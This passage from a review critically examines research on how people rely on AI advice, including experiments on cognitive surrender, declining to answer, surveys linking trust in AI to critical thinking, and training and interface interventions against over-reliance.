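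The philosopher Neil Levy raises a different doubt about the test in *What does the CRT measure?* (2023). He argues that the wording of the questions works like a hint, and that some people get them wrong because they are more inclined to accept what others seem to be telling them. This inclination is often rational, since people learn most of what they know from others. If he is right, the test partly measures deference, which would make it more relevant to AI use than Lau and colleagues suggest and their result harder to dismiss.

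### Writing about responsible AI

Lau and colleagues also tested ethical reflection. After the fact-checking task, the same 191 adults spent five minutes writing about how AI might affect them, other people and society, and what ethical questions it raises. GPT-4o graded each text from 0 to 4. Texts that mentioned only general pros and cons got 1, and those that named a specific concern, such as privacy or job losses, got 2. A 4 required the writer to connect the issues to principles such as fairness and propose realistic remedies.

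People who scored one point higher on the scale got grades from GPT-4o that were 0.21 points higher on average, and the total score explained 3% of the variance in grades. The reflection facet alone explained 6%. Participants also rated how deeply they had reflected in their texts, and the total score explained 9% of the variance in these self-ratings. The two measures differed most for the motivation facet, which covers wanting to understand AI. It explained 8% of the variance in self-ratings but almost none in the grades.

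The grades are open to question. Lau and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of another model, Claude Opus 4.1, and found good agreement (.79). This shows that the grading was consistent, but not that human readers would agree with it, and the two models may well give high grades for the same things. The marking guide also favours breadth, so a writer who lists bias and privacy and says when AI is safe to use can get a higher grade than one who thinks a single issue through. Participants had just answered questions about AI's effects on the environment and society, so some may have repeated those topics. They didn't have to judge an AI answer in this task, so it can't show whether reflecting on AI's effects helps people reject wrong answers.

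### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested cognitive reflection when participants had access to an AI assistant. They define cognitive surrender as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, so that the AI's answer overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while thinking about the rest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes surrender as happening when the output "supersedes rather than supports" the user's judgement.

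Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, who answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o and were free to ignore its advice. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The table shows the results of the first experiment, which had 359 participants.

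| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave's summary gives 15). These averages include the many questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If it affected only the answers of people who consulted it, it raised their accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong.

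The term "surrender" is stronger than the experiments can support. Across all three, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all these cases as cognitive surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. Participants got 54% of the questions wrong without a chatbot and 69% wrong with a wrong one, so most of those mistakes would probably have happened without it. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and asked the chatbot for confirmation would count as surrendering, as would someone who worked through its explanation and missed the flaw. Asking participants for their own answer first, as researchers do to calculate RSR, would have helped to separate these cases.

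On the figures in the table, access to such a chatbot improves accuracy overall if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time, assuming that people follow it at the same rates. In the experiment it was right about half the time, and participants who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in a summary of the research, concludes that the danger was deference to AI, not AI itself, but deference also produced the 25-point gain.

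Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best policy. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference that goes beyond what a system has shown it can do. Participants in the first experiment got no feedback, so they could not judge the system by its past accuracy. But these errors are much easier to find than an invented court case, because adding up the two prices shows that 10 cents is wrong.

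Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. Their confidence was not reliably lower if they happened to get more wrong advice.

### Who resisted wrong advice

Across the three experiments, people resisted wrong advice better if they had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), had a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking), or trusted AI less. Shaw and Nave compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who overrode it and got the question right. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of following the wrong answer by 4.4. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition divided those odds by about 2.2, and each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence divided them by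 about 2.7.

These traits may work in different ways. Someone who can solve the puzzle can see that the chatbot's answer is wrong, so the advantage of fluid intelligence may come from skill at puzzles rather than greater vigilance. Need for cognition had less consistent effects. In the first experiment, people who enjoy hard thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but those who did consult it were not reliably less likely to follow it. Part of their resistance may therefore come from not asking, which also means missing good advice. In the second experiment, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice. The finding on trust has the same weakness as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, because participants rated their trust after the task.

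Shaw and Nave did not use Lau and colleagues' scale, so their experiments can't show whether people who score high on it also resist wrong advice. The scale's link with need for cognition suggests that high scorers have a modest advantage at most, and its failure to predict scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test suggests they have none. Shaw and Nave's first experiment included a questionnaire on need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with a higher need for closure were more likely to adopt its answers.

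### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, time pressure reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse under time pressure, but whether its advice was right mattered much more. With 30 seconds per question, they answered 71% of questions correctly when the advice was right and 12% when it was wrong. There was no reliable sign that hurrying made people less selective about which advice to follow. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

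In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each question whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with payment and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (8% compared with 12%). By the signal detection formulas, d′ is about 1.2 with payment and feedback and 0.3 without, while the criterion is similar (0.8 and 1.0). Payment and feedback therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

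Even with payment and feedback, wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy, from 64% without the chatbot to 46% when it was available and wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback, which let participants discover that the chatbot was often wrong more quickly than people usually can outside the laboratory.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, but not whether people would have preferred to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this suspension of judgement, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose visual details they expected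 to be largely missing from online text, so that the chatbot would make up its answers. The chatbot ran on Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people could ask the live chatbot the questions, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later experiments used recordings of its wrong answers. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. In the versions with payment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

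| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI advice nearly eliminated refusals in every experiment, whether people asked for the advice or not. In experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions that people got right. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, while accuracy was 10%.

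The drop in refusals accounts for only part of the harm. In experiment 2 without payment, people without AI got 28 of every 100 questions right, declined 17 and got 55 wrong. People with AI got 10 right, declined one and got 89 wrong. Of the 34 extra wrong answers, 16 correspond to the drop in refusals and 18 to the drop in right answers, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. Guesses could succeed because the answer key was generous, accepting "a car" for a question about which vehicle a character drives.

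In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, by contrast, people kept most of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas many of the people answering film questions probably had no answer of their own to defend.

Payment helped only partly. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and got more answers right. Refusals also rose slightly in experiments 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, but they stayed far below the level without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on refusals, but found no evidence that it did.

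People's confidence may explain why payment restored so few refusals. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, answering pays on average for anyone with more than a 50% chance of being right. Participants in experiment 2 who had both AI and payment were 73.5% confident on average, so answering was sensible given their confidence, and their mistake was overconfidence. Participants without AI also answered too often. In experiment 3, for example, those with payment got 27% right and 32% wrong, so on average they would have earned slightly more by declining every question.

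### What wrong advice can and cannot show

Following good advice is usually sensible, so an experiment with a reliable AI can't easily show whether people have stopped judging for themselves or are just dividing the work with it efficiently. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by using wrong advice. The chatbot's record on these questions gave people no reason to rely on it, so they must have declined to answer less often because an answer was available and because of what they expected of the chatbot.

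The researchers go further and say that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants didn't know that. Nobody told them the right answers as they went along, and their experience with other chatbots may have given them good reason to expect correct facts about well-known films. Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by outcomes applies here too. The experiments show that people defer readily, but not that deferring was unreasonable given what they knew.

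The design also cannot show that AI advice does net harm. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three leading models in July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five acceptably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well and described a turtle as purple, when the answer key accepts green, brown or blue. All three models failed the question about the vehicle. Someone who gave GPT-5.5's answers instead of saying "I don't know" would have been right far more often than the people who worked without AI, and an average confidence of 76 would have roughly matched their accuracy.

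Marcoccia and colleagues say that they did not set out to estimate how accurate AI assistants are, and that no one has tested whether refusals would fall as much with advice that is usually right. If refusals did fall as much, people would gain on most questions and lose on the few where the AI was wrong, such as the one about the vehicle. Saying "I don't know" is most valuable on those few questions.

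### When withholding judgement is good thinking

How sure a person needs to be depends on the consequences. Answering is worthwhile on average if:

chance of being right > cost of a wrong answer ÷ (gain from a right answer + cost of a wrong answer)

If a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, people should answer when they are more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains, they should be more than 90% confident. A quiz contestant who is 75% sure should therefore answer when the stakes are even, but a nurse who is 75% sure of a dose should not give it when an error would do nine times as much harm as a correct dose would do good. Suspending judgement is good thinking when people's confidence matches how often they are right and is too low for the stakes.

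In ordinary life, people who say "I don't know" also have a reason to find out. The nurse can look up the dose, and someone who wants to know about a character's car can watch the film. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the people who overrode the chatbot had looked for other sources. They also counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer, although people can guess while knowing they may be wrong. The number of refusals is therefore only a rough measure of how well people recognize what they don't know.

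Some tests treat "unsure" as a failure. Lau and colleagues count it as a wrong answer, and they use the term "misread rate" for the share of "unsure" responses to statements that came with a relevant source. This is fair when the source shows whether the statement is true. But the supposedly relevant link for Dr Karen Schreiber, an invented person, led to a page about someone else with that name. A participant who read that page and remained unsure had understood the evidence correctly but was still marked wrong.

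The payment rule in the film experiments is a better model for scoring because it ranks declining to answer below a right answer but above a wrong one. Artificial Analysis's net score for AI models does the same. A test of people could combine this rule with confidence ratings and a mix of right and wrong advice.

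## Whether trust and frequent use weaken critical thinking

The experiments on cognitive surrender and on film questions lasted a single session, so they show how people respond to a chatbot at the time, but not whether months of use change how they think. Several surveys found that people who trust AI more, or use it more, report less critical thinking. But Lau and colleagues found that frequent users score higher on their scale.

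### Three explanations for one correlation

If a survey finds that people who trust AI more check its answers less, trust may be the reason they check less, because people see little need to check an answer they expect to be right. Checking may instead reduce trust, because people who check find errors and become warier, while people who never check go on trusting. Or neither may affect the other, and something else, such as the stakes of the task or the person's knowledge of the subject, may influence both.

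| Explanation | What should happen over time | What should happen if researchers raise trust directly |
|---|---|---|
| Trust lowers scrutiny | Trust rises, then checking falls | People check less |
| Scrutiny corrects trust | People check, then their trust moves towards the AI's real accuracy | Checking stays the same |
| Stakes or ability affect both | Trust and checking change when the task or the person's skill changes | Checking stays the same |

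If checking AI outputs makes people's trust more accurate, the negative correlation between trust and critical thinking should shrink or even reverse as models improve. People who check a poor chatbot's answers learn to distrust it, but those who check a very good one's answers find few errors and may end up trusting it more than people who never check.

Stakes alone could produce the correlation. Suppose workers use AI for 100 routine emails and 100 contract clauses. They trust it on 80 of the emails and 40 of the clauses. They check 20% of the emails and 70% of the clauses, whether or not they trust the AI. They therefore check 44 of the 120 outputs they trust (37%) and 46 of the 80 they don't (58%). A survey that ignored the type of task would show much less checking where people trust AI, even though trust had no effect on checking.

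All three explanations could be true at once. Researchers can't separate them with a one-time survey, though they can adjust for some of the other factors.

### Surveys of workers, the public and students

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, whose jobs consist largely of handling information. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI and reported whether they had thought critically during each one. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

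The survey's definition of critical thinking comes from Benjamin Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals, which covers six activities: recalling ideas, understanding them, applying them, analysing them, combining them and judging them. Workers were asked whether each activity took more or less effort with AI. Those with more confidence in AI tended to report less effort, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to report more, particularly in evaluating and applying AI's answers. Because this definition is much broader than Ennis's, less effort doesn't necessarily mean less careful judgement. For example, someone who no longer has to remember a formula saves effort on recall but can judge answers as carefully as before.

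Lee and colleagues adjusted for factors including the type of task, the worker's occupation and a general tendency to reflect on work. But stakes can vary within one type of task, since an email may go to a colleague or to a regulator. Other circumstances also seem to matter. Some workers said they relied on AI when a task was routine or unimportant, and others said they had too little time or knew too little about the subject to improve its answers. Ability could explain the result for self-confidence, because someone who knows a subject has more to compare an answer with. Confident people may also give more flattering accounts of their own thinking.

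The finished work also doesn't establish whether a worker thought critically. As Lee and colleagues point out, a worker who uses an AI draft unchanged may have thought carefully and decided that it needed no changes. A worker may also accept a correct but mediocre draft without much thought, which is a lapse in critical thinking but not over-reliance in the strict sense.

Another survey attributes weaker critical thinking to cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work such as remembering or calculating to an external tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. Offloading doesn't have to reduce critical thinking, since the effect presumably depends on what people hand over. A lawyer who uses a database to find a precedent can still judge whether it applies, unless they leave that decision to a chatbot.

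Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported a correlation of −.68 between AI use and critical thinking. He attributed about 60% of the link to offloading. The article has serious problems, which make it weaker evidence that AI use harms critical thinking than it appears.

Gerlich's measures don't match his conclusions. He describes the critical thinking scores as coming partly from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which people solve problems, but his published questionnaire has no such problems. In its eight questions on critical thinking, people report, for example, how often they evaluate sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. The offloading questions are about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, and don't mention AI. Even the question about AI use lists virtual assistants and recommendation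 algorithms as examples, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone uses chatbots.

The published figures also conflict. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −.68 and another as −.49, so AI use accounts for either 46% or 24% of the variance in critical thinking. The text gives almost the same figure as the weaker correlation for a single question about evaluating sources. A more complex model appeared to explain 37% of the variance, but it explained only about 12% in cross-validation, which tests a model on people whose data were not used to fit it.

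In *Correction*, published in September, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that duplicated another one and stated that the scientific conclusions were unaffected. But for the effect of education on "deep thinking activities", the new table gives the same figures that the other table gives for its effect on critical thinking scores, and two different outcomes should not produce identical results. The figures also imply that education explains about 86% of the differences in deep thinking, whereas another test in the article, on the same answers, implies about 2%. The table meant to show the effect of AI use on critical thinking also has no row for AI use.

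Age may also confound the results. Younger people used AI more and had lower critical thinking scores, but Gerlich's main regression lists education and not age among its predictors. The same regression found no reliable link between trust in AI and critical thinking after controlling for the other answers, which weakens the case that trust causes lower scores. Nearly half the sample had doctorates, so the results may not apply to the wider public.

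*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trust leads students to use AI routinely, and that routine use weakens their habits of thought. The study surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The table gives standardized estimates, which show how many standard deviations higher or lower the second measure is for each one standard deviation increase in the first.

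| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI and routine use | .64 |
| Routine use and reflection on one's own understanding | −.66 |
| Routine use and critical thinking in coursework | −.41 |
| Routine use and need for understanding | −.21 |

The estimated link between trust and critical thinking that runs through use is −.26 (.64 × −.41). "Reflection" here means noticing gaps in one's own understanding, but it has a different meaning in Lau and colleagues' scale.

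Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers used AI more, and through that use reported less critical thinking. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding on self-confidence, because being good with computers is different from being good at the task. The pattern was much the same regardless of students' experience with AI or how far they were into their degrees.

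Choudhuri and colleagues took the direction of these links from theory, not from their data. Students who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more because it spares them the effort, and a heavy workload could both increase AI use and reduce reflection. The model includes comfort with technology as an influence on AI use, but not as a direct influence on critical thinking, so it can't rule out all such explanations. The exact figures also need some caution, because the estimate for the link from trust to reflection through use is −.39, which falls outside its printed confidence interval of −.54 to −.45.

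Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students who hand over their thinking to AI could get less practice, find the work harder to do alone, and so need AI more. They call this a "cognitive debt cycle." Testing it would require following the same students over time.

### Employees surveyed three times

Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed US employees from various industries in three waves. Repeated surveys let researchers test whether people with more trust at one time later change in some other way. The usual method, a cross-lagged model, controls for each person's earlier level of the outcome, so it can separate a later change from a difference that was already there.

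They studied three kinds of trust. Calculative trust is usually defined as a judgment that the benefits of relying on something outweigh the risks, cognitive trust as a belief that it is competent and reliable, and affective trust as an emotional bond with it. An employee might start using an AI assistant because it saves time, come to regard it as reliable, and eventually feel attached to it. The results fit this sequence, with calculative trust leading to cognitive trust and cognitive trust leading to affective trust. Affective trust also influenced cognitive trust, and cognitive trust influenced calculative trust.

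Only calculative trust predicted critical thinking about AI; cognitive and affective trust did not. This is evidence against the claim that trust of any kind lowers scrutiny, since cognitive trust, the belief that AI is reliable, is the kind that should most obviously make checking seem pointless. Even a negative link with calculative trust would support only a narrower claim about people who expect to benefit from AI.

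Yamamoto and colleagues set out to test how trust affects critical thinking, so their results are less informative about whether scrutiny corrects trust. Repeated surveys also can't rule out every other explanation. If an employer introduced a better AI system and stricter rules for checking its outputs between two surveys, trust and scrutiny could both rise without either causing the other.

### Why frequent users can score higher

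Among the 290 US adults Lau and colleagues surveyed, those who said they used AI more often tended to score higher on the researchers' scale (a correlation of .26). The correlation was similar for motivation (.26) and verification (.23), but small and not statistically significant for reflection (.08). The sample left out people who never use AI, and 92% of participants used it at least a few times a week, so the result mostly compares regular users with heavy users.

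Lau and colleagues had expected a small positive link because people increasingly use AI to check claims and ask follow-up questions. Curiosity could also lead people both to use AI and to learn how it works. The wording of the items probably contributes too, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can hardly say she often checks AI content, even if she checks every answer. People who report more positive emotions in general also scored higher on the scale (.29), so a tendency to describe oneself positively may explain some of the link.

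Their results on trust are much weaker. They used a two-item measure of positive attitudes to AI, which included the item "I trust artificial intelligence". In the sample of 376 adults, this measure correlated at −.13 with the scale, accounting for less than 2% of the variance. Among the 290 AI users, the correlation was .14 and not statistically significant. These figures give little support to the idea that people who like and trust AI are generally less critical of it.

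Part of the conflict arises because the other surveys compared people, while Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks. An accountant may trust AI with a meeting summary and leave it unchecked, but distrust it on tax and check every figure. She would then check less on tasks where she trusts AI more, even if accountants who trust AI more overall check just as much as their colleagues.

The conflicting findings on frequency of use are harder to explain. Choudhuri and colleagues measured critical thinking in coursework with a version of Sosu's general questionnaire. A student could think less about her coursework while becoming more careful about the chatbot's answers. But scores on Sosu's questionnaire and Lau and colleagues' scale correlate at .70, which limits how far the two can move in opposite directions.

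The limit can be estimated by treating the three published figures as correlations from a single group: −.41 between use and general critical thinking, .70 between general and AI-specific critical thinking, and .26 between use and AI-specific critical thinking. Among people with the same general score, the correlation between use and AI-specific critical thinking would have to be

(.26 − (−.41 × .70)) ÷ √((1 − .41²) × (1 − .70²)) = .84

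A correlation that high is possible but implausible for two measures of this kind, so some of the difference must come from who was studied and what "use" meant. The students reported routine use for coursework, where AI can replace the thinking an assignment is meant to exercise. Lau and colleagues asked adults about use in daily life, which might mean looking up a recipe or rewording a message.

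The results also depend on which AI-specific questions a survey asks. Heavier users scored lower on the questionnaire that Kırcaburun used, which covers scepticism and openness. They may check more and want to understand AI, but be less inclined to doubt it. None of these surveys tested how well people judge AI answers, so the scores could also reflect how people see themselves.

Obedience to AI may be a better warning sign of weak critical thinking than trust. Lau and colleagues cite related work by Lau, Tong and others (2026) that links obedience to AI with less critical thinking when using it and more compliance with its unethical instructions. People can obey an AI without trusting it. For example, a warehouse worker may follow an AI scheduling system he considers unreliable because he thinks it has a manager's authority. Critical thinking could therefore be linked to obedience even if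 its link to trust is weak. The link with obedience doesn't establish whether obeying AI makes people less critical or whether examining its instructions makes them less willing to obey.

### Unaided judgement after using AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab to test whether AI use makes people worse at judging things for themselves, which questionnaires can't show. They recruited 105 adults online and analysed results from the 67 who finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

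The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each, participants first judged alone whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Participants changed their minds in 81% of conversations where their first judgement was wrong, and kept their judgement in 99% where it was right. Before the study began, the researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong, so following the chatbot was a good strategy. The results can't show whether people would have resisted bad advice.

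The effect on unaided accuracy is less clear. On the new items at the end of each session, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than at the start. On the items they judged before talking to the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7), and it had risen slightly in the second week.

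The judgements made before the chatbot appeared are the better test of lasting harm, because two weeks had passed since participants last used it in the study. These judgements did not improve, and it is unclear whether they got worse. The larger fall at the end of sessions may be a short-lived effect of having just had help. Rani and colleagues mention both dependence and mental fatigue as possible causes. Fatigue alone could explain the fall only if it affected people more in the later sessions than in the first, which could happen if they grew bored with the task.

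The fall in accuracy at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy dropped by 12.9 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. This looks more like a loss of what signal detection theory calls discrimination, here the ability to tell real items from fake ones, than a greater readiness to believe everything. Greater readiness to believe would also have raised accuracy on real items.

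Rani and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the same kinds of items without a chatbot, and they recommend one for future work. Such a group would have helped to separate the effects of AI from those of boredom, fatigue or differences in item difficulty. They conclude in their abstract that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", but their data can't confirm this.

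Participants' impressions of what they had learned were not a good guide to how well they judged news. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as sceptical of the chatbot at first but more confident in it later. One of them initially complained that it cited no sources, but four weeks later said it had taught them to compare credible sources. Yet the group as a whole was no better at judging news items unaided than at the start.

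Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to help detect cancer became worse at detecting it without AI. This study addresses the worry about lost skills more directly than a task with news headlines does, because the doctors were doing their own jobs.

Other experiments measure learning, which is related to judgement because people need knowledge to spot errors. Choudhuri and colleagues describe one by Barcaui, in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT while studying did substantially worse on tests weeks later. In another, by Kreijkes and colleagues, secondary school students who relied on AI-generated notes found the work easier but remembered less than those who wrote their own. A student who learns less history this way will have less knowledge to check a chatbot's history answers against, even if she is just as willing to check them.

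The order in which people think and ask AI for help may matter. In earlier research by Choudhuri and others, software engineering students benefited from AI when they used it to clarify a concept or get past an obstacle after working on their own. They ran into trouble when they used it while first learning a topic, or for complex programs they didn't yet know enough to build.

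## Whether training and interface design improve reliance

People who say they think critically about AI may rely on it better for other reasons, such as knowing more about the subject or having more at stake. Randomized experiments can rule these out. If people randomly assigned to critical thinking training then accept more correct AI answers and fewer wrong ones than an untrained group, the training is the likely cause. Researchers would also have to show that the training improved critical thinking, because a course or a warning label can change which answers people accept without making them think better.

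### The Bocconi and OpenAI experiment

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. Each class had access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training was a game with 12 two-option questions, worked examples and feedback. It taught students to link causes to effects, explain why a link holds and say when it might not. All the students then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could attract more alumni.

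Graders marked the advice from 1 to 5. Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor training. The training did not raise grades, but trained students more often explained why an idea would work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and when it might fail (by about 0.85). Their ideas were also more varied. Graders tended to give lower marks to answers with these explanations and to answers that differed most from everyone else's, which helps explain why the training didn't raise grades.

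The experiment measured the quality of students' work, not their reliance on AI. Nobody classified ChatGPT's suggestions as right or wrong, so the results can't show whether trained students rejected more of the wrong ones. A student who pasted in a good reply and one who questioned every line of it could have got the same grade. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says students weren't simply handing their assignments to ChatGPT and had to evaluate its responses. But Asirvatham and colleagues say their design doesn't trace how students reached their answers, and some of the gain may be output that students obtained without learning anything.

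OpenAI was directly involved in the research, which tested its own product. Four of the 12 authors worked for the company: two list it as their affiliation, one contributed while employed there and one was a paid contractor. However, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results.

Bocconi University says trained students continue to apply causal reasoning even when they have access to AI. The students did so in their written work, but the researchers had explicitly asked them to use the reasoning they had just learned, so the result doesn't show that they would use it unasked a month later. The researchers also assigned 13 whole classes to the four conditions, with only three or four classes in each, so differences between classes matter more than the number of students suggests.

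### Teaching people to judge AI answers

A much smaller experiment, reported in Puppart and Aru's (2025) *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did measure reliance. In it, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school read one of two texts. The intervention text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The control text only introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommended answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

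| | Literacy text (19 students) | Control text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination (d′), from these averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was. The students who read about ChatGPT's limits became more suspicious of it. Their d′, which measures how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones, also fell, but with so few students the drop could easily be due to chance. The text may also have failed to teach the most useful part, ChatGPT's limitations. Students who read it felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not reliably so about its limitations.

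Similarly, students who took more time over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who took more time over right recommendations rejected more of them. Across both groups, students who rejected a wrong recommendation found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Someone who can't solve a puzzle gains little by doubting ChatGPT's solution unless they can get help elsewhere.

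Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both experiments used simulated AI systems rather than chatbots. The warning about unfamiliar data is also more specific than a general account of how AI works, and gives people a way to decide which answers to doubt.

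Practice may work better than reading. The French students who handled incomplete prompts better after Clerc and colleagues' workshop had practised on prompts from other fields, so they applied what they learned to a new kind of task. Their answers to a questionnaire about AI hardly changed, and no part of the questionnaire showed a reliable shift, so a school that judged the workshop by questionnaire alone would probably have concluded that it did very little.

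People can still be misled by wrong advice after much longer training. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

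Another approach is to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examine why this has not fully succeeded in reducing over-reliance. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels and found sizeable groups on which a language model was error-prone, which shows that there are patterns to teach. But automatic methods for discovering such patterns had mixed results, so people may have been taught poor ones. They suggest testing whether people can use a pattern to anticipate errors. This would help show whether people over-rely on the model because they can't anticipate its errors or despite being able to.

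Some training aims to change which questions people ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions on 592 Australian adults who had not been to university. The materials made people less willing to ask higher-risk questions but not lower-risk ones. This is a sensible distinction to learn, but the study measured intentions. People who ask fewer risky questions may also still believe every answer they get.

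### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people and require them to think before they continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" gives staff a chance to notice a mistake. With AI, people might have to give their own answer before seeing the advice, or find a weakness in the advice before accepting it.

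Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several cognitive forcing functions in 2021. These are interface designs that prompt people to think about an AI's suggestion rather than simply accept it. They reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

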